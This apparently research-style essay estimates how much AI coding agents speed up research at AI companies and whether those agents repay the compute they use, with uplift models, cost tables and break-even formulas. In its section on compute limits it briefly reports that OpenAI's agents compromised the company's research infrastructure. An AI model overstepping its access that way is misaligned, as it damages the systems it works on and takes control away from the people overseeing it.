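The estimated uplift is about the same whether coding and other work are complements or substitutes. If they are complements, researchers respond to faster coding by moving their time to other work, so coding must have become much more than eight times as fast to yield eight times the code. The extra code is worth little, but researchers gain a lot of time for the rest of the job. If they are substitutes, researchers spend more of their time coding, so a smaller speed-up is enough to produce the same amount of code, and each extra line is worth more.

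This depends partly on a coincidence. When σ is close to 1, moving it away from 1 changes the logarithm of U by about

b(1 − b) × [(ln M)² / 2 − ln M] × (σ − 1)

The term in square brackets is zero when ln M is 2, so M is about 7.4, which happens to be close to Anthropic's figure of 8. If code output reached 20 times its old level, elasticities from 0.5 to 2 would give uplifts from 3.4 to 6.0.

Kwa also uses the model to reject very low elasticities. At σ = 0.3, coding would have to be about 114 times as fast, and researchers would now spend only 3.5 per cent of their time on it, which he finds implausible. Records of how researchers divide their time would settle this and give a better value for b. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies keep such records.

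### Objections to counting lines of code

AI may speed up low-stakes code, such as a plotting script, much more than code for a large training run. Kwa models this by giving high-stakes code the cube root of the speed-up that low-stakes code gets. If researchers used to split their coding time equally between the two, they now write low-stakes code 23 times as fast and high-stakes code 2.8 times as fast, and the uplift falls to 2.5. For other splits he considers plausible, the uplift is between 2.3 and 2.7.

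AI-written code may also be longer than it needs to be. The rough central estimate from METR's first trial is 1.83 times as many lines per job, which would reduce the increase in code per person from 8 times to 4.4 times. Combined with the distinction between low-stakes and high-stakes code, this gives an uplift of about 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa doubts that the true correction is much larger, because code per person rose from 2.5 times its old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026 and then to 8 times. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period, so a switch from human-written to AI-written code can't explain most of the later rise. But he also notes that people who no longer have time to read the code may let it become bloated.

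Some of the extra code may add something new but of little value. Kwa's examples from METR include diagramming all the dependencies between a project's tasks and redoing all of a project's statistics for a single check. He argues that such code can't be worthless if people choose sensibly what to produce. If AI makes a task 25 times as fast, the task is worth doing when its result is worth at least one twenty-fifth as much as the code a person could have written by hand in the time the task used to take.

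People may not choose sensibly, though, because working with AI agents can be fun and employees may feel they ought to use them. Kwa doesn't quantify this, but the Cobb-Douglas function can illustrate it. Suppose researchers now spend 70 per cent of their time on code instead of 50 per cent, only because they enjoy it. Their other work falls to 60 per cent of its old level, and the uplift from eight times as much code falls from 2.8 to 2.2.

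Nate Rush, Kwa's colleague at METR, thinks Kwa draws too much from a single measure. Rush suggests that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code might be closer to 2.5-fold. He is more worried that Anthropic's average covers everyone who has contributed code in the past 12 months, and so would rise if people who rarely write code stopped writing it.

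Kwa thinks uplift is probably above 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. He says it could be higher because his basic case counts only help with code. The table shows the research speed-up that follows from his case and from the main corrections, with compute held fixed. The third column uses Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 on labour, as Kwa does, and the last uses one third, which is close to labour's recorded share of Anthropic's spending.

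| Assumption | Researcher uplift | Research speed-up (0.55) | Research speed-up (one third) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight times the code, b = 0.5 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Half of coding time was low-stakes | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| AI code is 1.83 times as long | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Only 2.5 times as much real code | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| AI also makes other work 1.3 times as fast | 3.2 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

None of these rows reaches a doubling of research progress, even though they all start from the same eightfold increase in code.

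### What Anthropic says about its pace

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams to compare their output using Claude Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI. The median answer was four times as much. The question covered only the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most of the barely useful work. Anthropic still expects that the true figure was somewhat lower. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which assesses an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR also doubts that surveys like this produce well-calibrated answers.

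The following month, Anthropic said that AI was still well short of producing a sustained doubling of the company's overall progress. Kwa points out that the uplift could still be above 2, because doubling progress requires an uplift of about 3.5 under the 0.55 rule. The staff's fourfold estimate exceeds that and would give a speed-up of 2.1, but with an exponent of one third it would give only 1.6. Anthropic may also be measuring something broader than research progress, and it hasn't published its method.

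Anthropic's position had changed little by August, when it said AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs of R&D Acceleration* (2026). More recently, Woodhouse's *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* reports that Anthropic has acknowledged its current pace could be twice that of 2024 and 2025. Unlike the earlier comparisons, this one is with past years, so it could also reflect added staff and chips.

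METR has tried to separate these causes with Anthropic's unpublished data, measuring progress on the company's private capability index. In its report, quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration that began in late 2025. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. If the pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast. That matches Kwa's basic case, but the agreement may be chance because the 80 per cent is a guess and the index is Anthropic's own.

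According to Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI Futures Project and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano moved their forecasts earlier after the report came out. Zvi thinks they were right to, but should have done so months before, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already published much of the evidence.

Anthropic has also begun to use Slack messages and other internal documents to measure how much of its research AI carries out. Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90 per cent of the work, Claude either led or did large parts of the task under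 closer direction.

These shares don't translate directly into a speed-up. If AI took over 26 per cent of researchers' old workload completely, they would be 1.35 times as productive by Amdahl's law. But the 26 per cent may include work that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, so without AI the company would presumably have left most of those errors unfixed.

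Agent-hours are even harder to interpret. Reuters reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. If they ran around the clock, that would be about 24 agent-hours for every hour worked by the company's roughly 5,300 employees. An agent-hour must therefore add far less than an hour of a person's work. Otherwise, progress would probably have more than doubled, even with Greenblatt's heavy discount for large workforces.

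### Experiments per person at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the most direct evidence on experiment throughput. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. The increase coincided with greater use of Codex, the company's coding agent, but OpenAI notes that its compute also grew significantly. The extra compute may explain the increase, which would suggest that a shortage of compute had been limiting researchers. OpenAI also doesn't say how large the experiments were, and if researchers ran more but smaller ones, they might have learned no more than before.

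By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Most of this work was engineering. Research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January and kept growing, and agents also did much more run monitoring and troubleshooting. High-level planning remained a tiny share of their output. Attendance fell at several teams' sessions for helping researchers fix their experiments, and one team stopped holding them. This suggests that a shortage of engineering help had been delaying experiments, although these accounts are partly anecdotal.

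Agents still need supervision. Over the six months to July, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. According to Noahpinion, the futurist Ramez Naam takes OpenAI's data to show that AI can still automate only short pieces of research. The data support that as a description of what agents can do alone, but they are weak evidence of how much time agents save. If an engineer spends half an hour correcting an agent on a task that would have taken her six hours, the agent has failed to automate the task but has still saved her more than 90 per cent of the time.

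*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, by Naam, estimates that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. Kwa's basic case implies a somewhat smaller shortfall. Its research speed-up of 1.8 over Cunningham and colleagues' 16 index points is about 3.6 per cent per point, roughly a quarter of the 15 per cent they calculated was necessary. Naam also saw no sign in September that progress had accelerated, but METR's later findings at Anthropic contradict this, at least on the company's private index.

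### The same gap in ordinary software

Most software companies don't train models, so they offer a comparison in which research compute can't be the limit. In a study by He and colleagues (2026), pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase, rose to 2.09 times their baseline. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent.

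A rise of 180 per cent in coding activity is a 2.8-fold increase, while releases rose only 1.3-fold. If the same relationship held for larger increases, eight times the code would come with about 1.7 times the releases. That is almost the research speed-up in Kwa's basic case, though here no experiments were waiting for GPUs. The comparison is loose, since 180 per cent is the top of a range and a release isn't a unit of research. But it shows that output can rise much less than code for reasons unrelated to research compute.

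Epoch AI studied the public code for OpenAI's Codex agent. It used three language models to estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would have needed for each accepted change by 41 core contributors. By these estimates, contributors produced more than 24 hours' worth of work on 8 per cent of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 1 per cent in the last quarter of 2025. On three quarters of working days, they produced less than 12 hours' worth. The three models' estimates often differed by a factor of 2.5, and Epoch AI treats the results as an upper limit on time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

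### Whether a compute limit explains the gap

In Kwa's basic case, code output speeds up 4.5 times as much as research does. Coding's share of the job accounts for a factor of 2.8, and compute accounts for the remaining factor of 1.6. So even in a model that gives compute nearly half the weight, most of the gap comes from work that AI doesn't speed up. The factor of 1.6 follows directly from the exponent in Greenblatt's rule, so it isn't evidence that compute is scarce.

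OpenAI provided better evidence when it restricted work on Astra, its newest class of models, on 7 August 2026. In the following week, the GPUs assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent. Those assigned to other models rose by 17 per cent, which made up for about 85 per cent of the fall. These figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the GPUs involved, and that total allocation fell by only about 2 per cent. Researchers evidently had other work ready for the freed GPUs, many of which should have stayed idle for longer if a shortage of engineers had been holding back experiments on the other models.

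This supports Ruthenis's view that leading companies have little spare research compute. However, OpenAI measured only how many GPUs it assigned to jobs, and as the cluster records show, an assigned GPU may do little useful work. Researchers could also have filled the free capacity by enlarging existing runs, which takes almost no engineering. A few weeks earlier, after OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted their work to a more restricted system. Engineering labour was probably one of the limits then, but OpenAI had also deliberately paused some training.

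There is also direct evidence of other limits. Anthropic says human code review has become a bottleneck as staff produce more code. It now has Claude check every proposed change, and estimates that these checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. It also says staff have come up with far more ideas, tools and projects than it has the capacity to pursue. The cause could equally be too few processors or too few people with the judgement to choose what to pursue.

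Anthropic tested this kind of judgement with 129 moments from real research sessions in which the researcher had chosen a poor next step. It showed its models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64 per cent of the time. But in 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. AI can catch some mistakes, but it can't yet replace a good researcher's choices. This fits Anthropic's statement that its acceleration is mainly in engineering, not research judgement.

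The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has accelerated but that each step costs more than the last, as Noahpinion reports. We would expect costs to rise if progress depended on ever larger experiments, but also if the remaining ideas were harder to find, so rising costs don't settle whether engineering labour or compute limits experiments.

Companies could distinguish these explanations with records they probably already have. Working code for new experiments should spend a growing share of its time waiting for GPUs if compute is the limit, or for approval if review is. A shortage of research taste would be harder to detect, because experiments would run promptly and fill the available GPUs, but fewer of them would lead to changes in the company's models.

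## Whether AI assistants repay the compute they use

Kwa's estimates hold compute fixed, so they leave out the chips that AI agents run on. Ruthenis thought agents might use so much compute that leaving routine engineering to people would be more efficient. Greenblatt answered him in early 2025 with a rough calculation.

### The cost of 50 copies

Greenblatt imagined managing 50 copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each would write 70 tokens a second for a quarter of the time and spend the rest waiting for experiments. At $15 per million tokens, a year of this costs:

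50 × 70 × ¼ × 31,536,000 seconds × $15 / 1,000,000 ≈ $414,000

He rounded this to $400,000, or $8,000 per copy. The price includes the provider's markup, which an AI company running its own model wouldn't pay. But he left out input tokens (the text a model reads), reasoning that they are much cheaper than output.

One commenter asked what would happen if the manager spent another $400,000 on GPUs for experiments. Divided among fifty copies, that would give each one $8,000 a year, or $1.22 for each hour it spent waiting. At the time, this was almost exactly the hourly price of one H100 on Vast, a marketplace for rented GPUs. One GPU per copy seemed like too little compute for a leading AI laboratory.

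Greenblatt replied that a company would probably spend at least five times as much on experiments as on inference, and perhaps far more. In his example, a researcher has "2k gpu hours" at two dollars each, which he calculated as $35 million a year. That is the cost of running 2,000 GPUs all year, or 17.5 million GPU-hours. At that scale, the 50 copies would add only about 1 per cent to the cost of the experiments. If the researcher had only 2,000 GPU-hours, they would cost $4,000, and the copies would cost a hundred times as much as the experiments. The relative cost of assistants therefore depends heavily on how much compute the researcher already has.

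### The same estimate at late-2026 prices

Input tokens add more to the cost than Greenblatt assumed, because an agent rereads its earlier work at every step. If an agent writes 500 tokens per step and rereads 100,000, rereading costs four times as much as writing, even if the provider charges only a fiftieth of the price for each reread token.

An agent's actual cost is a safer starting point. In Epoch AI and METR's MirrorCode benchmark, agents rebuild a program without seeing its source code. Clark reports in *Import AI 466* that Claude Opus 4.7 completed one of these tasks in 14 hours for $251. That is about $18 an hour, whereas Greenblatt's figures imply less than $4 per active hour. At Opus 4.7's rate, his 50 copies would cost about $2 million a year. Even this could be too low, since OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cost about $60 an hour in Kirgis and colleagues' study.

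Token prices have fallen since then. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in November 2026 that they were down nearly 60 per cent since May, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). If the agent's whole bill fell by that much, the 50 copies would cost about $785,000.

By contrast, rental prices for H100 GPUs rose on longer contracts between October 2025 and April 2026, according to the price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 customers were paying specialist cloud companies an average of $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. IntuitionLabs found list prices of $3.99 at two smaller providers and $6.88 at Amazon.

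| H100 rental | Date | Price per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Longer contracts | October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 |
| Longer contracts | April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 |
| Completed rentals, specialist providers | mid-October 2026 | $2.74 |
| Median advertised price | mid-October 2026 | $3.53 |
| Runpod and Lambda, list price | October 2026 | $3.99 |
| Amazon, on demand | October 2026 | $6.88 |

The two dollars per GPU-hour used in the worked example is now somewhat low for a new customer. At $2.74, the commenter's comparison comes out much as it did in 2025:

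| Basis | Cost per active hour | 50 copies for a year | H100s each copy could rent while waiting, for the same money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's estimate, early 2025 | $3.78 | about $400,000 | 1.0 |
| Opus 4.7 on MirrorCode | $17.93 | $1.96 million | 2.2 |
| The same, with tokens 60% cheaper | $7.17 | $785,000 | 0.9 |

The copies are far more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a small group should need far fewer than 50. MirrorCode estimates that a person would need between two and 17 weeks for the task that cost $251. At the low end of that range, with 40-hour weeks, the agent cost about $3 for each hour of human work it replaced.

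If an assistant at this price did half of the 20 hours of engineering work in each of the worked example's experiments, it would cost about $31 per experiment, equivalent to 11 GPU-hours. That is about 2 per cent of the compute in a 500-GPU-hour experiment and well below the 50 GPU-hours originally assumed for the assistant. However, rebuilding a program with a known correct output suits an agent unusually well. An agent that needed ten times as much compute for research code would use more than a fifth as much as the experiment itself.

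### How much uplift is enough

Let s be the share of research compute that assistants take, and u the researcher uplift they provide. Under Greenblatt's rule of thumb, research output changes by a factor of:

u^0.55 × (1 − s)^0.45

Assistants break even when this equals 1. Solving for u gives:

u = (1 − s)^(−0.45/0.55) ≈ (1 − s)^(−0.82)

This break-even is an unpublished calculation based on Greenblatt's rule. Assistants that take 20 per cent of compute need to make researchers 1.20 times as productive, and those that take half need to make them 1.76 times as productive. The table compares these figures with results under two assumptions less favourable to assistants. One gives compute an exponent of two thirds, and the other uses the CES formula with r = −0.4 and a weight of 0.45 on compute.

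| Share of compute used by assistants | Greenblatt's rule | Compute exponent of two thirds | CES, r = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.04 | 1.11 | 1.04 |
| 20% | 1.20 | 1.56 | 1.22 |
| 40% | 1.52 | 2.78 | 1.67 |
| 50% | 1.76 | 4.00 | 2.13 |
| 90% | 6.6 | 100 | no uplift is enough |

When AI assistants use a small share of compute, the degree of substitution between labour and compute has almost no effect on the uplift they need to provide to make up for it. The weight on compute matters more, but even with an exponent of two thirds, assistants that use 5 per cent of compute need to provide only an 11 per cent uplift.

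Uplift doesn't help if compute is a strict limit. Assistants are then worth using only if they save more compute on experiments than they consume. If they take 20 per cent of the chips, they have to cut the GPU-hours per experiment by at least 20 per cent. They could do this by fixing inefficient code, stopping bad runs early or choosing better experiments.

This test is easier to pass with large experiments. At $2.74 per GPU-hour, an agent that uses $100 of tokens and saves 10 per cent of an experiment's compute pays for itself if the experiment would otherwise have used more than about 365 GPU-hours. The agent need not cost more when the experiment uses more GPUs, because the same code change can run on eight or 8,000. The potential loss is also smaller relative to the cost of the experiment. For the worked example's 2,000-GPU-hour experiments, spending $31 on help that saved no compute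 would reduce throughput by only 0.6 per cent.

A company can pass the break-even test and still be running too many agents, because the first ones probably do the most useful work. Suppose researcher uplift is proportional to s^e, where e measures how much additional assistant compute helps. Under Greenblatt's rule, research output is highest when:

s = 0.55e / (0.55e + 0.45)

If doubling the compute for assistants makes researchers 7 per cent more productive, e is about 0.1 and the best share is 11 per cent. If doubling it makes them 23 per cent more productive, e is 0.3 and the best share is 27 per cent. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of e for a research organisation. Jaffe and Sherburn's trial of longer thinking comes closest, but it measured compute efficiency on small tasks, and its result was consistent with no gain.

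### What share the agents take at Anthropic

AI companies don't appear to publish their token use per engineer, but Anthropic's other disclosures allow a rough estimate. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time. If each cost as much as Opus 4.7 did on MirrorCode, they would use $4.7 billion of tokens a year at customer prices. Anthropic's compute for training, research and internal use was costing about $11.9 billion a year in the first half of 2026, so the agents would seem to account for 40 per cent of it.

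However, customers pay much more than the compute costs. Anthropic spent about 15 cents on serving its customers for each dollar they paid. At that ratio, an $18 agent-hour needs about $2.60 of compute, roughly the hourly rent of one H100. The 30,000 agents would use about $700 million of compute a year, or 6 per cent of the total. If they were active only a quarter of the time, as Greenblatt assumed, their share would be below 2 per cent.

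The higher of these estimates comes to about $890,000 per employee a year at customer prices and $130,000 at cost, compared with average staff costs of about $1.3 million. All of these figures could be several times too high or too low. Some agents probably run on cheaper models than Opus 4.7 and others on more expensive ones. The 15-cent ratio covers every kind of customer. Excluding final training runs from the total would raise the agents' share a little.

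Even so, Kwa's uplift figures are well above break-even. If the agents use 6 per cent of the compute, the break-even uplift is 1.05 under Greenblatt's rule and 1.13 if compute has an exponent of two thirds. Kwa's basic case has an uplift of 2.8, and the lowest of his corrected figures is 1.6. Subtracting the agents' compute reduces the research speed-up in the basic case only from about 1.8 to 1.7. The basic case would come close to break-even only if the agents took 40 per cent of the chips and compute had the larger exponent, which would raise the break-even uplift to 2.78.

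That conclusion holds only if AI assistants make researchers more productive. If the slowdown in METR's first trial applied to research, even free agents would reduce output. The conclusion also depends on labour having some effect on research at today's level of compute. Under the strict minimum rule, extra labour has no effect for a group whose compute has run out.

### The case for running no copies

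Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, written in early 2025, makes the starkest case for the opposite view. It argues that leading laboratories are short of compute for experiments, not of researchers. An AI researcher uses chips that could instead run the best human researchers' next experiment, so the company should run no copies of it unless its ideas are better than theirs. On this account, a model whose ideas are 90 per cent as good as the best human's will generate none of the ideas the company tests.

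The magazine supports its premise with a remark by Sholto Douglas, then at Google DeepMind, that the Gemini programme might be five times faster with ten times the compute. If this relationship is a power law, compute's exponent is 0.70. If doubling all inputs also doubles output, labour's exponent is 0.30, close to the less favourable case above. To break even, assistants that take 6 per cent of compute would then need an uplift of about 1.15, and those that take 20 per cent would need 1.7. These uplifts are hard to achieve by the standards of 2025, but that doesn't imply that the right number of copies is zero.

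The argument arrives at zero because it treats copies as little more than a source of ideas. The magazine considers a "proto-AI researcher" that has worse ideas than people but does the engineering faster, and expects it to add little. It suspects that writing experiments is only a small part of the job. But Owen's interviewees described engineering and debugging as a large part of it, and engineers can also reduce the compute that experiments need. The magazine also suggests that a laboratory might give most of its compute to a few excellent researchers and have most other staff improve their efficiency. Copies with no good ideas could do some of that work.

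Researchers can choose which of a model's ideas to test, so the quality of its best ideas matters, not the average. Suppose the quality of its ideas is normally distributed around 90 per cent of the best human's, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. About one idea in 15 would then be at least 5 per cent better than the best human's. Generating 15 ideas costs very little compared with running one 500-GPU-hour experiment, which now costs about $1,370. The difficulty is recognising the good idea without testing them all. The magazine expects this to be hard, and the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study did badly at this kind of judgement.

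Inference Magazine notes that each additional human researcher also has to take compute from somebody else, so hiring more may not make sense. Yet AI companies are still hiring quickly, at very high pay. They may be making a mistake, or hiring for other work, but their behaviour is hard to reconcile with the view that only the best researchers' ideas deserve compute.

The magazine allows two exceptions. Copies could be worth running if they predicted experimental results better than people do, because a good prediction saves the compute the experiment would have used. They could also be worth running if inference became much cheaper. *TasteVal* provides some evidence for the first exception, since Claude Opus 5.5 typically matched the best human expert with less than half the GPU-hours.

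But those experiments were too small for the GPU time saved to be worth the market price of the tokens. An attempt cost $282, of which its 40 GPU-hours would account for at most about $110 at $2.74 each. The remaining $170 would have rented more GPU time than the whole attempt was allowed. If the model could choose equally well among experiments a hundred times as large, it would save more than 2,000 GPU-hours for a similar token bill. That is untested, and choosing well may be harder when each result takes days.

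Another of the magazine's assumptions no longer holds for at least one company. Anthropic's prospectus shows most of its compute going to research, training and internal use, whereas the magazine guessed that laboratories use about 60 per cent to serve customers, 30 per cent to train the next model and only 10 per cent for experiments. If copies had to fit within that 10 per cent, they would quickly crowd out experiments.

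### Whether the cost per task is falling

Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about the economics of AI, has argued that the cost of AI agents is rising exponentially as they take on longer tasks, and that some models already cost nearly as much per hour as a person. One reader of the AI Futures Project's forecast said his own costs had risen too. He was spending more than $1,000 on tokens, and each further task he automated cost as much as he used to spend on AI in a month. He worried that AI might be able to do a researcher's job several years before anyone could afford to use it for that.

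One of the forecast's modellers replied that abilities tend to get cheap quickly once they exist, citing Epoch AI's price data. He compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 on METR's tasks. GPT-5 cost slightly more on tasks that take a person ten minutes, but GPT-4o couldn't do two-hour tasks however many tokens it used. Anthropic's newer model needed about a fifth as many tokens as one released two months earlier to reach a similar score on a programming benchmark. Each token cost 1 to 1.7 times as much, so the cost per task fell three- to fivefold.

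Both sides can be right, because Ord is describing the hardest task AI can do each year, while the modeller is describing the price of a particular task over time. The engineering for a small experiment changes little from year to year, so its cost should fall. A company that keeps giving its agents longer projects could still see its bill rise. In early 2025, Inference Magazine cited an average cost of $3,400 for a visual puzzle that people find trivially easy. Weeks' worth of programming for $251 looks like a huge improvement, although the tasks have little in common.

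The speed of the decline is much less certain than its direction. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research with fixed numbers of people and fixed compute for running AI researchers. It distinguishes efficiency, the research output AI gets from a unit of compute on tasks it can already do, from capability, the share of tasks it can do at all. Published estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ by a factor of about ten. That disagreement accounts for 45 per cent of Tadepalli's uncertainty about whether AI research could accelerate by itself, more than any other input.

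In Tadepalli's model, cheaper inference also soon stops helping if AI can't do some research tasks. Tadepalli sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.61. If AI can do half of them, agents that supply ten times as much labour as the human staff would multiply research labour by about 4.3, and an unlimited supply of agents would multiply it by only 5.9. More capable AI raises that ceiling, but the same compute then has to cover more tasks unless efficiency improves or chips are added. The model leaves out experiment compute, so the ceiling would apply even if GPUs for experiments were free.

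Business customers seem increasingly able to get most of what they want for less money. Ara Kharazian, chief economist at the payments company Ramp, says a fairly cheap model can now do a lot of work, and that the firms using AI most are slowing their spending fastest, according to ot.gr's *Η ανήσυχη αγορά, η πτώση των τιμών στα tokens* (2026). If research groups behave the same way, assistants will take a smaller share of their budgets as prices fall. Frontier companies may differ, since they can always give an agent a harder problem.

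### When GPUs are scarce

Phillips (2026) points out in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that token prices and GPU rents moved in opposite directions in 2026. A blended token price compiled by Silicon Data rose during the summer and then fell sharply by November. ot.gr attributes the fall to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. AI labour has become much cheaper relative to compute for experiments for anyone who buys both. But a price war lowers the provider's profit without reducing the GPU time each token takes, so an AI company that runs its own agents gains compute for experiments only if that GPU time also falls.

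Assistants have probably made experiments more expensive for everyone else. In the spring, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that H100 rents had risen 40 per cent, and listed soaring demand for Claude Code among the causes, along with open models and newly funded AI companies. At that increase, a research group with a fixed GPU budget can buy 29 per cent less compute. Under Greenblatt's rule, it would need an uplift of about 1.3 to get back to where it was, even if it had never used an assistant. Assistants caused only part of the rise, so the burden they add is smaller than this.

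Buying tokens can also displace fewer experiments than their price suggests. According to SemiAnalysis, on-demand H100s were sold out from February to April 2026. A group that couldn't have rented more GPUs at any reasonable price gave up no experiments by spending the money on tokens.

An AI company faces a different trade-off, because its agents, experiments and customers all share the same chips. When it runs an agent, it gives up the most valuable other use of those chips, which may be worth far more than the rent it pays. Observer reports that by November, customers renewing multi-year rentals of Nvidia's older chips were paying up to twice their original rate. A company that had locked in an old rate could therefore have leased out its chips for much more than it was paying.

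An hour on an H100 has the same alternative uses whether the chip is running Claude or training a small test model, so a shortage of chips doesn't change how a company should divide them between agents and experiments. Ruthenis's objection is still partly right, because a shortage makes both more expensive relative to human engineers, who use little compute while they write code.

At least on tasks that suit agents, they are currently so much cheaper than people that a rise in chip prices would matter little. Two weeks of a person's time on the MirrorCode task would cost $12,400 at $155 an hour, the lower of the two engineering rates estimated from Anthropic's accounts. That is about 50 times what the agent cost. If chips became 15 times as expensive and token prices rose in proportion, the agent would still cost less than $4,000.

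The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks the price of renting an H100 could rise 15-fold. He argues that if one H100 could run a software engineer as good as a person, it should rent for more than $250,000 a year, or about $28.50 an hour, as Clark reports in *Import AI 467*. Assistants would still be cheaper than people at that price, because a chip can run all night. Experiments would be affected more, since one that uses 500 GPU-hours would cost about $14,000 and take up 500 hours that an AI engineer could have used. Engineering labour would then be limited by compute too. Patel expects prices to fall again eventually, once robots can make chips cheaply.

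By late 2026 there were signs of a glut instead. The hourly rent of a B300, one of Nvidia's newer chips, had risen from $4.55 to $7.72 in a year but fell by 7 per cent in November. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* links this to new American export rules, which left Asian data centres with capacity they had meant to rent to Chinese firms. Parekh's *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (2026) reports that Anthropic had returned chips and SpaceX had cut its rents.

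Some AI companies were reselling rented GPU time they didn't need, according to World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失*. For a company with idle chips that it can't resell at a good price, running an agent costs little more than the electricity. But the main GPU rental indexes had stayed fairly stable, so some companies may have had spare GPUs while researchers elsewhere were still waiting for them.
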